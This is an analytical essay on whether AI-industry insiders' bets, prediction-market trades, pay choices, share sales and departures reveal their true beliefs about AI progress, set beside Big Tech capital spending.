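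A person who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win. Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this in January 2017 by having Caplan, the skeptic, pay Yudkowsky $100 up front, so that Yudkowsky could spend the money before the catastrophe he fears. If AI has not wiped out humanity by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted the bet only if he saw at least a 50% chance of extinction by 2030. But the bet is also a 13-year loan, in which $100 grows to $200 at about 5.5% a year after inflation. If he could otherwise borrow or save at 2%, he needed to see only a 35% chance. Someone who would otherwise have borrowed at 6% should have accepted even if he saw no chance of extinction by 2030. Yudkowsky also said, half in jest, that he wanted to benefit from Caplan's record of never losing a bet, and that the wager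 did not necessarily reflect a firm forecast.

An AI engineer who expected catastrophe could make the same kind of bet for far more than $100. She would need to find someone who trusted her to repay, but a person who expects the world to end has little reason to keep enough savings to do so.

### Offers that Elon Musk ignored

Musk is an insider, since his company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and he has passed up several chances to bet on his forecasts. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged his suggestion that AGI could arrive by 2029. When Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Marcus offered him a $1 million bet. Marcus made the same offer after Musk predicted in August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.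 Marcus wrote that Musk answered neither offer. Musk would probably have lost the 2024 bet, since AI Forecast Ledger graded that prediction a miss.

His silence is very weak evidence that he doubted his own forecasts. A million dollars is less than a thousandth of one percent of his fortune, so winning would bring him almost nothing, while losing would embarrass him and give Marcus a publicity victory. Suppose 2% of billionaires who believed such a forecast would accept the bet, and 1% of those who doubted it would. Then 98% of believers and 99% of doubters would refuse, a likelihood ratio of 98/99, so a refusal would be almost no evidence of doubt. Other people decline bets because they dislike gambling. When Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer, one commenter gave detailed predictions for the milestones but had no interest in betting money on them.

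### Secret trades on OpenAI's plans

People can bet on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi without giving their names to the public. Each contract pays $1 if a specified event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a buyer who pays 30 cents should think the event is at least 30% likely. An employee who knows that her company will release a model on Thursday could pay 30 cents for a contract that is almost certain to pay $1.

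Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Another new account appeared two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, made more than $16,000 by betting that he would return, and never traded again.

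A similar pattern appeared in December 2025, when a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI staff made all these trades. Business partners, journalists with advance notice and employees' friends could also have known the dates, and some traders may have guessed. People are also more likely to suspect winners, because a new account that bets heavily on the wrong date doesn't look like an insider's.

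If employees did make the browser bets, they probably risked little of their wealth. The 13 accounts staked about $24,000 each on average, while employees who sold less than the maximum in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale received about $8.3 million each. An employee with that much money might still worry far more about losing her job and unvested shares than about losing the stake.

### The Google case and the new rules

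In the largest known case, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, on May 27, 2026. They allege that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on which people would top Google's list of the year's most popular searches. According to the complaint, he first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd ahead (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*).

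If the allegations are true, these trades are excellent evidence of Spagnuolo's beliefs about search rankings but no evidence of his beliefs about AI. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Employers were slow to address such trades. For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor contacted more than 100 companies and other organizations in early 2026 and found that few had explicit rules. OpenAI was an exception and had updated its policy shortly before it fired the employee. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* reports that the web company GoDaddy extended its insider-trading policy to prediction markets in April, and that its spokesperson said existing insider-trading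 laws did not cover these markets.

Prosecutors took a different view a month later and charged Spagnuolo with wire fraud, money laundering and violations of commodities law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, filed a civil complaint the same day. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a listed company. Google put him on leave and called such betting a serious breach of its policies. Polymarket has rewritten its rules to bar people from trading on contracts where they might have confidential information or could influence the outcome.

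These rules make prediction markets fairer but less useful for learning what insiders think. A researcher who has tested an unreleased model may have the best-informed opinion on when AI will reach some milestone, and may be barred from betting on it for that reason. Insiders who trade anyway are willing to break the rules, and their views may not be typical of their colleagues'.

### Why hidden trades reveal little about long-term beliefs

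A secret trade is more likely than a public bet to reflect what the person making it believes. Brundage and Marcus wanted readers to see their bet, and each could gain attention from it even if he lost. An employee who trades through an anonymous account gets no such attention and trades because she expects to make money.

An insider's prediction-market trade usually concerns a narrow question. Someone who knows that a model will come out on Thursday can profit by betting on the date even if she thinks the model is a disappointment. The person who bet on Altman's return may have known how the board's negotiations were going without having any opinion about AI. Like the insiders in Jeng and colleagues' study, these traders seem to know mostly about a company's near future.

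Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* explains that prediction markets offer longer-term contracts, including some on when AGI will arrive. But these are less attractive than short-term contracts to someone with inside knowledge, even someone with strong views about 2030. Suppose a contract on AGI by the end of 2030 costs 30 cents, and a researcher thinks it has a 60% chance of paying out. She expects to double her money in about four years, a return of 19% a year, but with a 40% chance of losing everything and a possible dispute over what counts as AGI. If she also knows that her company will release a model next Thursday, a contract on that release, also at 30 cents, would more than triple her money within a week with almost no risk.

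## Pay packages: what companies offer and what staff accept

Insiders who aren't allowed to bet on their employer's models still choose which job to take and on what terms. A pay offer shows what a company's leaders think someone is worth to them. They pay with shareholders' money, so the offer, like capital spending, is limited as evidence of their own beliefs. Accepting an offer can show what the worker believes, but only if she turned down something she might have preferred, such as more cash or a rival's shares.

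### The price someone puts on a dollar of stock

Suppose a company offers a researcher a choice between $500,000 in cash and RSUs worth $800,000 at the current share price. If she takes the RSUs, the value she puts on each dollar of stock is at least

$500,000 ÷ $800,000 = 62.5 cents

This is only a minimum, as with the odds of a bet. If she takes the cash, she values a dollar of stock at no more than 62.5 cents.

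A person can meet that minimum without being unusually optimistic about the company. The less cautious executive in Hall and Murphy's model had ordinary expectations and valued restricted stock at 80 cents on the dollar. He would value the RSUs at $640,000, so he would also take them. If the researcher instead chose $500,000 of RSUs over $500,000 of cash, that would be good evidence of optimism.

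The headline figures can be misleading. If the researcher expects to leave after only three quarters of the RSUs have vested, she must value each dollar of stock she will receive at 83 cents or more. If instead the company is private and its official share price is out of date, the RSUs might be worth $1.2 million, which would lower the minimum to 42 cents.

An employee's choice between shares in two AI companies shows which company she prefers at the prices offered, but she may think both are overpriced.

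### What OpenAI's staff accept

OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Of that, £87 million went on salaries and £168 million on shares, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, which is roughly £790,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares per person.

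Staff could accept two thirds of their pay in OpenAI shares without having much faith in the company. The average salary alone is about 20 times what a typical full-time worker in the UK earns, so even an engineer who thought the shares were worthless would have an excellent reason to take the job, unless a rival offered her more cash.

The average cost per person was £1.1 million the year before. OpenAI may have become more generous, but its share price also rose steeply, which can make share awards more expensive. Paying in shares also saves cash, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Directors who were sure the shares were far too cheap would have a reason to pay more in cash.

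OpenAI has also made its shares less risky to accept. New employees used to wait a year before any shares vested. In 2025 the company cut the wait to six months and then abolished it, The Wall Street Journal reported that December. A recruit who has doubts can now join, keep the shares that vest in the first few months and leave.

Employees care about being able to sell their shares. SpaceX moved a vesting date from May to April 2026, and Bloomberg's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) reported that the change was expected to ease staff's worries about how much stock they could sell after the IPO.

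### Meta's offers to researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered a few AI researchers packages worth $100 million or more. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old startup co-founder, turned down Meta's offer of about $125 million in cash and stock over four years. After meeting Mark Zuckerberg, he accepted about $250 million, up to $100 million of which could be paid in the first year.

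These sums are small compared with Meta's spending on data centers. *Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each if they hit goals* (Zillman, 2026) reports that Meta expected its capital spending to reach as much as $135 billion in 2026. Deitke's package averages $62.5 million a year, less than 0.05% of that, so a researcher who makes the equipment even 0.05% more productive is worth his pay. Once a company has decided to build this much, its leaders have a reason to make such offers whether they are confident about AI or just afraid of wasting the chips. The offers therefore add little to what the capital spending already shows about their beliefs.

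Deitke could have stayed at his startup, so his first refusal suggests that he valued staying at more than $125 million or expected Meta to raise its offer. His later acceptance is poor evidence of what he thinks about AI progress. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its shares could hold their value even if its AI research disappointed, and the value of any cash in the package doesn't depend on Meta's research or its share price.

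Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to The Wall Street Journal. Meta disputed that description. Refusing so much money would ordinarily be strong evidence that Tulloch believed in his startup, though the top figure depended on bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. He joined Meta in October 2025. Outsiders don't know whether he changed his mind about the startup or received better terms.

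### A free choice between cash and shares

SpaceX gave its staff a simpler choice in 2025, the year before it merged with xAI. They could take part of their pay as cash or shares, and SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus what two senior executives chose. The executives' decisions were mainly about a rocket and satellite company, so they reveal little about beliefs about AI, but they show how much detail it takes to interpret such a choice.

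SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, took $726,923 of her salary as RSUs at the full price of $37 a share. By the earlier calculation, she valued a dollar of stock at a dollar or more. But half of these RSUs vested five days after the grant, and the rest vested in November, when the company valued its shares at $42.40. The amount was less than 1% of her $85.8 million total pay for the year.

Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, took his whole $825,000 salary in cash. The options he could already exercise were worth about $82 million at $42.40 a share, and he may have wanted some money that did not depend on SpaceX, so his choice does not necessarily mean he was less confident than Shotwell.

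Shotwell made a larger choice with her long-term award. She could take $4 million of it as cash or RSUs vesting over five years, or as options vesting over six. She chose options on 324,325 shares at $37, three for every RSU that the same money would have bought. If S is the share price when she exercises them, the options beat the cash when

324,325 × (S − $37) > $4,000,000, or S > $49.33

They beat the RSUs when

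3 × (S − $37) > S, or S > $55.50

So the shares had to rise by a third for the options to beat cash, and by half for them to beat RSUs. Even so, her choice may not have needed much optimism. SpaceX's own accounts valued the options at $6.1 million, more than $1.50 for each dollar of cash she gave up, so the trade was worthwhile if a dollar of options was worth at least 65 cents to her. Hall and Murphy's less cautious executive, who had no special optimism, valued his at almost that much, 63.5 cents.

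SpaceX also ran two plans that let employees buy shares with part of their pay. One sold shares at a discount, so even an employee who doubted the company could profit by selling at the first opportunity. The other charged full price, so an employee had little reason to join unless she wanted more SpaceX shares. Participation in the full-price plan would be one of the better measures of what ordinary staff believed.

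### Awards that pay only for extreme success

Some executives have accepted awards that pay out only if their company becomes several times more valuable or achieves something extraordinary. The table gives the main terms of four of these awards.

| Award | Market value or share price required | Other conditions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla to Elon Musk, 423.7 million shares | $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, in 12 steps | Operating goals, including a million robotaxis and a million robots | Shares vest between 2033 and 2035 |
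| SpaceX to Musk, 1 billion shares | $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, in 15 steps | A permanent Mars colony of at least a million people | Musk must still work for SpaceX |
| SpaceX to Musk, 302 million shares | $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, in 12 steps | Data centers beyond Earth delivering 100 terawatts of computing a year | Musk must still work for SpaceX |
| Meta to six executives, options on 653,865 shares each | Share prices from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12 | None | Options expire in March 2031 |

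Tesla granted Musk's award on September 3, 2025, and shareholders approved it on November 6 (Tesla, *Form 8-K*, 2025). The shares were worth $141.5 billion on the grant date, according to the pay consultancy Meridian (2025). Musk's two SpaceX awards would be worth about $760 billion together if the company reached their highest market-value targets, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026).

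Meta disclosed its options in March 2026, when its shares stood at $592.92. The Reuters reporters Dey and Paul calculated that the share price would have to rise by 88% to reach the lowest exercise price and more than sixfold to reach the highest, at which Meta would be worth over $9 trillion. If Meta hits the price targets by February 14, 2028, the options vest then. If it misses them, the options vest in installments up to August 2030, but they stay worthless unless the share price rises above the exercise price before they expire.

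An executive has no reason to refuse free options just because the target is far away. If Meta reached its top target, each executive's options would be worth $625.6 million, according to *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen and Yu, 2026). An executive who saw only a 1% chance of that would still have an expected gain of about $6 million, and would lose nothing if Meta missed the target. Believers and doubters would both accept, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and acceptance is weak evidence of what an executive believes.

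Three of the Meta executives also received 79,324 RSUs each, worth $47 million at the March price, and RSUs, unlike the options, don't need the share price to rise to be worth something. Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026) describes the program as an effort to retain executives, and a company would want to keep good managers whatever it believed about AI. The awards would be much stronger evidence of the executives' beliefs if the executives had given up their RSUs for extra options.

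In an article that Tesla filed with the SEC, the company's chair, Robyn Denholm, defended Musk's award by pointing out that he "gets nothing" if he misses the goals. Of the votes cast for or against the award, 77% were in favor. Denholm's point is a fair defense of the cost to shareholders, but it also means that they could vote yes without expecting Musk to meet the goals. A shareholder who thought a million robots were impossible would lose almost nothing by approving the award, and might gain if it kept Musk interested in Tesla.

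Musk benefits from the SpaceX awards even if he never meets the conditions, because he can already vote the shares. The market-value targets may be the easier conditions to meet. SpaceX was aiming for a value of more than $2 trillion when it listed, which would meet the first four targets in the larger award. To keep any of the shares in that award, he also needs there to be a city on Mars.

In exchange for the smaller award, he gave up 25.2 million shares that he had already earned under an xAI award. SpaceX canceled them in March 2026, along with the rest of the xAI award, and replaced them with restricted shares that depend on data centers in space. At the June offer price of $135, the 25.2 million shares would have been worth $3.4 billion. This is the only real sacrifice among the four awards, and it suggests that he takes computing in orbit somewhat seriously. But Fortune (2026) notes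 that his SpaceX awards come on top of an existing stake worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the shares he gave up were worth well under 1% of that stake. He also received the right to vote 302 million shares of a class with extra votes.

Boards can also change a difficult target later. Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, held 4 million options that would vest only if the company produced enough free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending. In January 2026, a month before the merger with xAI, the board replaced this with a target for operating profit before depreciation. Every $10 billion of such profit earns Johnsen options that would have been worth about $43 million at the June offer price. The new measure excludes both the price of a data center and the loss of value as its chips age, so spending more on equipment no longer reduces the award. The board may have had good reasons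 for the change, since heavy investment can make free cash flow a poor measure of progress.

Awards like these may cause some of the spending that observers treat as evidence of belief. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant quoted by Zillman, says such awards "create undue risk-taking". Suppose a company's shares cost $600, and a huge project has a 10% chance of raising them to $1,500 and a 90% chance of cutting them to $450. The average result is $555, so shareholders lose $45 a share on average. But an option to buy a share at $1,116 gains $38 on average. An executive who owns three times as many of these options as shares therefore gains on average by approving the project, even though he knows other shareholders will lose on average.

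### The chief executive without shares

Sam Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly. He said in an interview published in October 2026 that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by the startup funder Y Combinator (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, owns a large stake but put in no money of his own, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026).

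Altman's lack of shares is not evidence that he doubts OpenAI. He runs what began as a nonprofit, and he now says declining equity was a mistake because it made people trust him less. He loses nothing by expressing regret, but it does suggest he was thinking about how the choice would look. He also says he already has all the possessions he wants.

Altman has other investments that depend partly on OpenAI. A document shown in court in May 2026 listed more than $2 billion of his holdings in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). These stakes might be good evidence that he expects demand for AI to grow if he had bought them recently with his own savings, but a small early investment can also grow to that size. OpenAI's contracts could also raise the value of its suppliers, and he would then gain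 from OpenAI's spending whether or not it paid off for OpenAI. By the time the list came out, state attorneys general and Musk had accused him of self-dealing.

### What people give up when they leave

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, was prepared to lose his vested shares, which people normally keep when they resign. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing all their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million and that he said made up roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After the policy became public, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back vested shares, so he kept them.

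Few AI insiders have made a choice so costly relative to their wealth, and it is hard to see why anyone would fake this one. Kokotajlo gave up the money so that he could speak freely about safety. He expected AGI soon and had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. If anything, his belief in rapid progress made the sacrifice larger, because it gave him reason to think the shares would become much more valuable. An observer who knew only that an employee had given up most of his wealth in OpenAI might have concluded that he did not expect rapid progress.

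Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, also risked a fortune for a reason other than scaling. He had lost trust in Altman's leadership. When he and other directors removed Altman in November 2023, he owned $4 billion of vested shares, according to a report on court evidence reposted by techyes. Most of the staff threatened to quit, which could have destroyed much of the shares' value. Within days, Sutskever supported Altman's return.

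Researchers who leave to try a different technical approach provide more direct evidence about scaling. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta at the end of 2025 after 12 years. He has long argued that larger language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, develops world models, which learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. LeCun was not one of the Meta officers who must report their shareholdings, so outsiders don't know how much unvested stock he gave up.

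A well-known researcher's stake in a newly funded company can be worth more than what he gives up by leaving. AMI reportedly raised about $1 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. A founder who gave up $40 million of unvested RSUs for 15% of a company with that valuation would hold shares worth $525 million on paper. He would come out ahead if he valued them at about eight cents on the dollar or more, so he could gain by leaving even if he thought his approach would probably fail. LeCun may also have wanted more control, because Meta had reorganized its AI work in 2025 around a new team building large language models. His departure therefore adds only a little evidence about his beliefs beyond what he had said in public for years.

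Sutskever had similar help when he left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year. Since then he has said scaling alone will not be enough and the field needs new ideas. His OpenAI shares were vested, so he probably gave up little of his fortune to act on that view.

Scott Gray, an engineer who specialized in making AI software run fast on chips, left OpenAI in August 2026 after ten years. He describes himself as independent and exploring approaches inspired by the brain, according to 新智元's *万亿IPO前大震荡！OpenAI三天走俩高管，十年元老改简介走人* (2026). If he has no investors, nothing offsets the unvested shares he gave up, so leaving cost him more than founding a well-funded startup would have. But his earliest grants probably vested years ago and would now be worth a great deal, so he can probably afford to work on whatever interests him, even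 if he expects OpenAI's current methods to keep improving.

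## Where the signals agree with capital spending and where they part

While insiders made these choices, their companies' capital spending rose every year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $155 billion in 2023, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), part of a running count by the blog Platformonomics. The blog's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $251 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025, including equipment acquired through finance leases. Other totals for 2025 are nearer $410 billion, probably because companies define capital spending differently. Epoch AI built a consistent series from the regulatory filings of these four companies and Oracle, and found that capital spending grew 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025.

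In February 2026 the four companies planned to spend more than $630 billion that year, Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune. By late October they planned to spend $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives these October figures and puts third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027.

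The companies have also signed contracts that run for years. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) reports that Alphabet's total was nearly eight times the figure a year earlier, and puts Meta's commitments at over $800 billion and those of the four companies and Oracle together at over $3 trillion. Adding these sums to the yearly figures would count much of the money twice, because it will appear as capital spending when the companies pay it. Some of it will never count as capital spending, since the commitments include energy and, at Alphabet, inventory.

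This spending is a costlier signal than it was in 2023. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Investors have also punished some of the spending. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports one such fall in October.

The one clear hesitation in capital spending in these years is hard to interpret, although a cut should in theory reveal more than another increase. Starting in late 2024, Microsoft slowed data center construction, gave up leases and told investors that spending would grow more slowly, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. It was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI, its biggest customer, at the time, so it may have had doubts about OpenAI rather than about AI in general.

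The table puts the main insider events beside the spending, including two not discussed earlier. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip maker AMD, sold shares in November under a trading plan (Insider, *AMD CEO Lisa Su sold $35.5 million in shares*, 2026). Four days later Peter Thiel, a director of Palantir, bought shares in his company (Ehsan, *Corporate Insiders Are Buying Stocks at the Fastest Pace Since May 2025*, 2026).

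| Period | Four companies' capital spending | Insider events |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $155 billion | OpenAI staff sell at a valuation of at least $80 billion |
| June–September 2024 | $251 billion in the full year | Huang sells over $700 million of Nvidia shares |
| December 2024 | | OpenAI staff can sell up to $1.6 billion |
| October 2025 | $416 billion in the full year | OpenAI staff sell $6.6 billion |
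| February–April 2026 | $305 billion in the first half | Anthropic staff sell less than the $6 billion investors wanted |
| June–September 2026 | $210 billion in the third quarter | Stevens sells about $1.35 billion of Nvidia shares |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI buys about $7 billion of shares from staff |
| November 16, 2026 | $205–225 billion implied for the fourth quarter | Su sells $35.5 million of AMD shares |
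| November 19, 2026 | | Anthropic's founders sell about 1.4% of their holdings |
| November 20, 2026 | | Thiel buys $122 million of Palantir shares |
| November 27, 2026 | | Rao sells about $75 million of Anthropic shares |

### Three explanations

Insiders have sold billions of dollars of shares while their companies spent hundreds of billions on data centers. Three explanations could account for any one insider's behavior.

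- Cheap shares: she expects AI to keep improving and thinks the market undervalues her company.
- Full price: she expects AI to keep improving, but thinks the share price already reflects it or wants to spread her risk.
- Hidden doubt: she doubts that AI will keep improving and goes along with the spending because of her job, her rivals or her investors.

| Signal | Cheap shares predicts | Full price predicts | Hidden doubt predicts | Seen so far |
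|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Rises | Rises | Rises while rivals spend | Rises |
| Sales at listed companies | Mostly for tax and bills | Regular, larger after price rises, much kept | Large, until little is left | Regular, most kept |
| Purchases | Common after price falls | Rare | None, except for show | Rare |
| Tender offers | Few sell | Many sell a part | Most sell all they can | Many sold; amounts kept unknown |
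| Stock-market listing | Holders keep shares once free to sell | Holders sell a part | Holders sell out as restrictions lift | Founders sold little; staff sales unknown |
| Own savings | More AI shares | A wide spread, which may include AI | Away from AI | Almost unknown |
| Bets on AI progress | Accepts fair odds | Accepts fair odds | Refuses or bets against | Very few bets |
| Pay | Shares over equal cash | Cash over equal shares | Cash even over a larger sum in shares | Staff rarely get the choice |

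Rising capital spending is consistent with executives thinking their companies' shares are cheap, thinking they are fully priced, or privately doubting AI. Heavy share sales are evidence against the first explanation, but the other two both predict them. So executives selling shares while their companies spend more does not by itself show that they have hidden doubts.

Suppose an observer at first gives a one-third chance to each of three explanations, which are that insiders think their shares are cheap, that they think the shares are fully priced, and that they secretly doubt AI. She thinks rising capital spending together with large insider sales has a 10% probability under the first explanation and 80% under each of the others. After seeing both, she should give the first explanation a 6% chance and the other two 47% each. The evidence makes it unlikely that insiders think their shares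 are cheap, but it doesn't help her tell whether they think the shares are fully priced or secretly doubt AI.

Now suppose she learns that the sellers kept most of their shares for a year when they were free to sell them. If the probability of this is 95% under cheap shares, 70% under full price and 20% under hidden doubt, the chance of hidden doubt falls from 47% to 20%, and full price rises to 69%. The shares people keep when they could sell therefore help distinguish the two explanations far better than the shares they sell. All these probabilities are invented, but this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

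It would help to know what insiders buy after selling their employer's shares. Someone who buys shares in other AI companies is spreading her risk within the industry, whereas someone who doubts the industry would move the money elsewhere. Bets on what AI will be able to do would also help, because they don't depend on share prices. But outsiders almost never see where the proceeds of a sale go, and few insiders make such bets.

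Some people won't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. An insider who expects rapid progress but thinks the data centers will never earn back their cost would sell shares while betting that AI abilities will improve quickly.

### Chip suppliers' insiders sold as orders grew

Nvidia is the most striking case of insiders selling while the business boomed. When Stevens began his largest round of sales, the company's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. AllMind AI, a stock-research service, reports that Nvidia insiders had sold $4.8 billion more stock than they bought over five years, and that none had bought shares on the open market since December 2020.

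Despite the absence of insider buying, Nvidia's share price rose from about $13 in December 2020, adjusted for later splits, to about $155 on November 24, 2026. For most of those years, an outsider who took the lack of purchases as a warning would have missed one of the largest gains in stock market history. The insiders already had plenty of Nvidia shares and received more as pay, so even those who thought the shares were cheap had little reason to buy. This weakens the prediction that insiders will buy shares they think are cheap, at least at companies that pay heavily in stock.

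CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, shows more clearly how someone can doubt a company's share price and still expect AI to advance quickly. Its insiders sold over $5 billion of shares after it listed in 2025, mostly in that first year, according to Barchart. The shares later fell by more than half from their peak, although they were still worth about twice the offer price. But CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% in the latest quarter Barchart describes, so demand for AI computing had not collapsed. The company's profit margin had fallen, and a seller could have worried about that or thought the shares were overpriced. Many of the sales also took place under prearranged plans, and totals like this one can include sales by early investment funds that have to return money to their clients.

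### Two companies' staff and two sets of founders

OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, while Anthropic's sold less than investors wanted to buy. This contrast is weak evidence about AI progress, because both workforces build similar systems and read much the same research, and if AI stalls it will probably stall for both. The contrast is more likely to come from differences in the price on offer, how close each company was to going public, and how long staff had waited for a chance to sell.

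Anthropic's shortfall is still mild evidence that hidden doubt isn't widespread among its staff. Staff who expected AI to stall should have wanted to sell everything they could at a $350 billion valuation. Some doubters might have held on for a better price at the listing, but they would have been betting that nobody else would lose faith before they could sell.

Anthropic's founders kept nearly all their shares in November, but the lock-up bars them from selling more until spring 2027, so we can't yet use their holdings to tell the explanations apart.

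Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, has long been free to sell his shares. In 2025 he sold 25 million of them for $5.7 billion, the largest sale in Bloomberg Law's *Bezos, Catz, Dell Cash Out Billions as 2025’s Top Inside Sellers* (2026). He kept over 97% of his stake in Amazon, which was about to plan $200 billion of capital spending. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he was helping to fund and run a new AI company, Project Prometheus. Nobody can trace money from the sale to the startup, and he also funds a rocket company. But his role at Project Prometheus makes it unlikely that he doubts AI, even though the $5.7 billion of sales, viewed alone, could easily have been taken as a sign of doubt.

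### The public argument over insider selling

Commentators who treat insider selling as a warning usually cite totals for the whole market. Insiders at US companies sold $77.6 billion of shares in the first half of 2026, the second-highest pace in more than 20 years. Msika (2026), in *US corporate insiders selling stocks at near record pace*, called this a classic red flag to some investors. In January, nearly 1,000 executives sold shares and only 207 bought them, the widest gap in five years. Joe Gilbert, a fund manager, thought executives saw the risks of high share prices and were locking in profits, according to Oninvest's *Insiders mostly sold off stocks amid the S&P 500's record highs*.

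Williams, a writer for the investment site The Motley Fool, applies the argument to AI companies. He grants that their insiders are well paid, but concludes from their trades that they don't see their own shares as a good deal. He adds that every major new technology since the mid-1990s has gone through an early bubble. That may be right, but it doesn't depend on whether insiders sold shares. Williams owns shares in Alphabet and Meta, two of the companies he thinks a burst bubble would hurt, so he can evidently believe a warning and still hold the stock, as an insider can.

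InsiderTrades' *The AI Tech Paradox* argues that AI shares had risen so much in 2025 that people paid in stock had good reason to sell some. It also points out that investment institutions were buying, though this is evidence only of what the institutions thought. Reuters' *U.S. corporate insider selling jumps in February as market volatility rises* (2026) reports that personal financial planning often explains insiders' trades, but that analysts thought the gap between sales and purchases might still signal caution.

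The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Williams mainly makes a claim about price, which someone who sells to diversify after a big rise can accept. Neither side has shown that insiders doubt AI's progress. The warnings have had a mixed record so far. The S&P 500 index of large US companies first passed 7,000 in late January and closed November at 7,345, so investors who sold after the January warning missed a modest gain. Those who sold after the July warning avoided a small loss.

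Lakonishok and Lee's study gives the market-wide version some support, but its evidence is too thin to forecast the fate of today's giants.

### Whether the selling is unusual

Dollar totals rise with share prices even when insiders sell the same number of shares. Su sold 70,000 AMD shares at about $507 each, for $35.5 million. In November 2023, when AMD traded near $120, the same 70,000 shares would have raised $8.4 million. Headlines that report only the dollar total would make the $35.5 million sale look about four times as large.

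The same correction for share prices makes the figures for the first half of 2026 much less striking. Insiders' sales were 20% higher than a year earlier, but the S&P 500 had also risen by about a fifth, from an average of very roughly 5,800 in the first half of 2025 to 7,000 in the first half of 2026. Insiders therefore probably sold about as much stock as before. According to First Trust's *Factoid* (2026), the only larger total was $119.5 billion, in the first half of 2021. The index averaged about 4,000 then, and at those prices the 2026 sales would have come to about $44 billion, little more than a third of the 2021 figure.

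Purchases are more unusual. Insiders bought $6.9 billion of shares in the first half of 2026, up only 3% from a seven-year low. Adjusted for higher share prices, they bought about 15% less than a year before. They sold 11 times as much as they bought, compared with nearly five times in the decades that Lakonishok and Lee studied. Pay can explain the higher ratio, since companies now give executives far more stock than they did in the 1970s and 1980s, which leaves them more to sell and less reason to buy. Share prices can't easily explain it, because they raise the value of purchases and sales alike.

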